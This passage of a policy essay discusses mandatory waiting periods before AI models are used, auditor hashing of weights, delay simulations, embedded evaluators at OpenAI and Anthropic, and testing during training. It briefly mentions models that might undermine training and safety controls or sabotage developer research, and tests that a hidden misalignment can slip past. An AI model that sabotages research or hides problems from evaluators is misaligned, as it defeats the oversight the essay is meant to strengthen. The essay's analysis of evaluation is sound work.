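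The same logic applies to a wait before internal use, where the company loses the research that staff could have done with the model during the delay. But a ban on using a model doesn't require anyone to test it, so a company could spend the 60 days working on something else.

### What a fixed wait would look like

annawang's proposal goes into the most detail. A developer would save versions of a model throughout training and send an auditor a hash of each one, meaning a short fingerprint of its exact weights. The clock would start when the auditor received the hash. This would deal with a recurring complaint about AI testing, that evaluators examine one version and the company uses another, because any change to the weights would change the fingerprint.

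The rule would cover a new family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small improvements would count together, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by making many of them. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident.

Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking it but thought developers would then save fewer versions for testing. She also worried that better training methods would pile up during the pause, allowing a sudden jump afterwards.

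A longer wait doesn't automatically provide more testing, though. If a developer files one version a week and each waits 90 days, about 13 versions are waiting at any time. If the same testers divide their time equally among them, each version gets about seven days of their full attention (90 ÷ 13). With a ten-day wait, each would also get about seven days, because a new version still arrives every week.

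The extra calendar time would help with tests that can't be hurried, such as trials of an agent's behavior over several weeks. To give each version more attention as well, the developer would have to hire more testers or fully test fewer versions.

### Is the wait too short, or too long?

Much of the criticism of these proposals is about how much they would slow AI progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted AI's abilities to grow more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up, and hoped this would give it an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the proposed wait would add much less time. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37.

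The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait. But it stays fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates aren't independent of Gould and Bostock's, which came from a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one.

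Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a very dangerous level of ability. Even if each wait delayed everything by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

If a 60-day wait for testing slows research this little, a company has less reason to evade it, and testers still get the full 60 days. None of these simulations measures how quickly testers find faults, so they don't show whether 60 days is enough.

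An alternative to waits is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it can use to make AI more capable. elifland and romeo (2026) compare the two in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They think a cap would be about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap could also help evaluators who keep hitting usage limits, if companies gave them some of the computing power it freed.

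### When the wait becomes a deadline

Staff will plan around the last day of a fixed wait. If a company can start using a model on day 60, its researchers will have work ready for that morning, and an evaluator who asks on day 59 for two more weeks will delay them all. Although the FDA's deadline was a maximum and this wait would be a minimum, both give people a date on which they expect an answer.

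Waits can also create a rush afterwards. Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan of Netflix describe this in the summary of their 2026 QCon San Francisco talk, *The Freeze Paradox*. When a company stops releasing software after a failure, bug fixes and security patches have to wait, and the backlog of changes reaches users all at once when releases resume. An AI company with a dozen versions waiting could face something similar, but only if it intended to use most of them.

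A better rule would require both the wait and the tests. The developer could file a list of planned tests along with the hash, and on day 60 it would have to explain in writing why any were unfinished. The auditor could then extend the wait. This rule would cost more to run, and companies might file short lists that are easier to finish, so the auditor would also need to approve the list.

Patel's amendment has a different drawback, which is that without public use during the wait, millions of people couldn't look for faults that a few experts might miss. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, also wants companies to use only publicly released models in their research, partly so that outsiders can see what the models can do.

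Releasing a model to find its faults makes sense if the main danger is that it will sabotage its developer's research. But if the main danger is that it will help strangers make weapons, the release could cause the harm that testing was meant to prevent. The same model could pose both dangers, so a sensible rule would require tests for weapons assistance before any public release.

### Evaluators inside the company

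An evaluator who works inside a company doesn't have to fit all their testing into the last days before launch. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI agreed to its own trials the following month. Apollo Research planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) to study whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them safe, and whether anyone could detect it. If all six worked full time, they would put in 24 person-months of work, far more than a few evaluators can in a fortnight.

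Testing time is worth much less if the evaluators can't see what they need. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), Alex Meinke of Apollo complained in December that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the agreement and what Apollo received.

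Other evidence suggests that the access is narrower than OpenAI's Sam Altman promised. On 12 September he pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more limited six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests, and EconoTimes reports that Transluce didn't consider its access comparable to an employee's.

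Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the trials because nobody forced OpenAI to hold them, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI says they fulfill a different commitment, under an agreement with the White House, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

Apollo secured the right to describe publicly any limits on its work, and it used that right within three weeks. This protects against bad news being hidden, even though OpenAI can remove confidential information from the final report. It also makes a narrow assessment less likely to be mistaken for a thorough one.

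Embedding has other drawbacks. The company must trust outsiders with valuable secrets and spend staff time helping them. The outsiders may become reluctant to criticise colleagues they see every day, or a company they rely on for future invitations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A four-month trial also has a deadline, so its last weeks could be as rushed as any launch.

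### Testing during training

Some tests can begin before a model is finished. Anthropic has described a procedure in which its staff look for warning signs of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour the developers didn't intend, and try to identify the cause. They then undo as much of the later training as necessary and try again. They start using the model widely inside the company and releasing it only when it seems well aligned, and they continue to monitor it.

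This approach catches problems when they are easier to fix, and it reduces some of the pressure in the final weeks. But evaluators have to repeat their most important tests on the final version. Each round uses computing power, and stopping to investigate can delay training.

Repeated attempts can also let a bad model through. Suppose each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of producing a model with a serious hidden problem, and the tests catch 80 per cent of such models and never reject a good one. A single attempt then has a 10 per cent chance of producing a bad model that passes and a 40 per cent chance of producing one that the tests stop. If the company keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that it ends up with a bad one rises to about 17 per cent, since one in six models that pass is bad.

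That calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If developers adjust the training until a warning sign disappears, they may remove the sign without fixing the problem, which would make the true figure higher. A company can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret from the people training the model and using them only on the final version. But it then has to leave enough time at the end to run those tests and act on the results.
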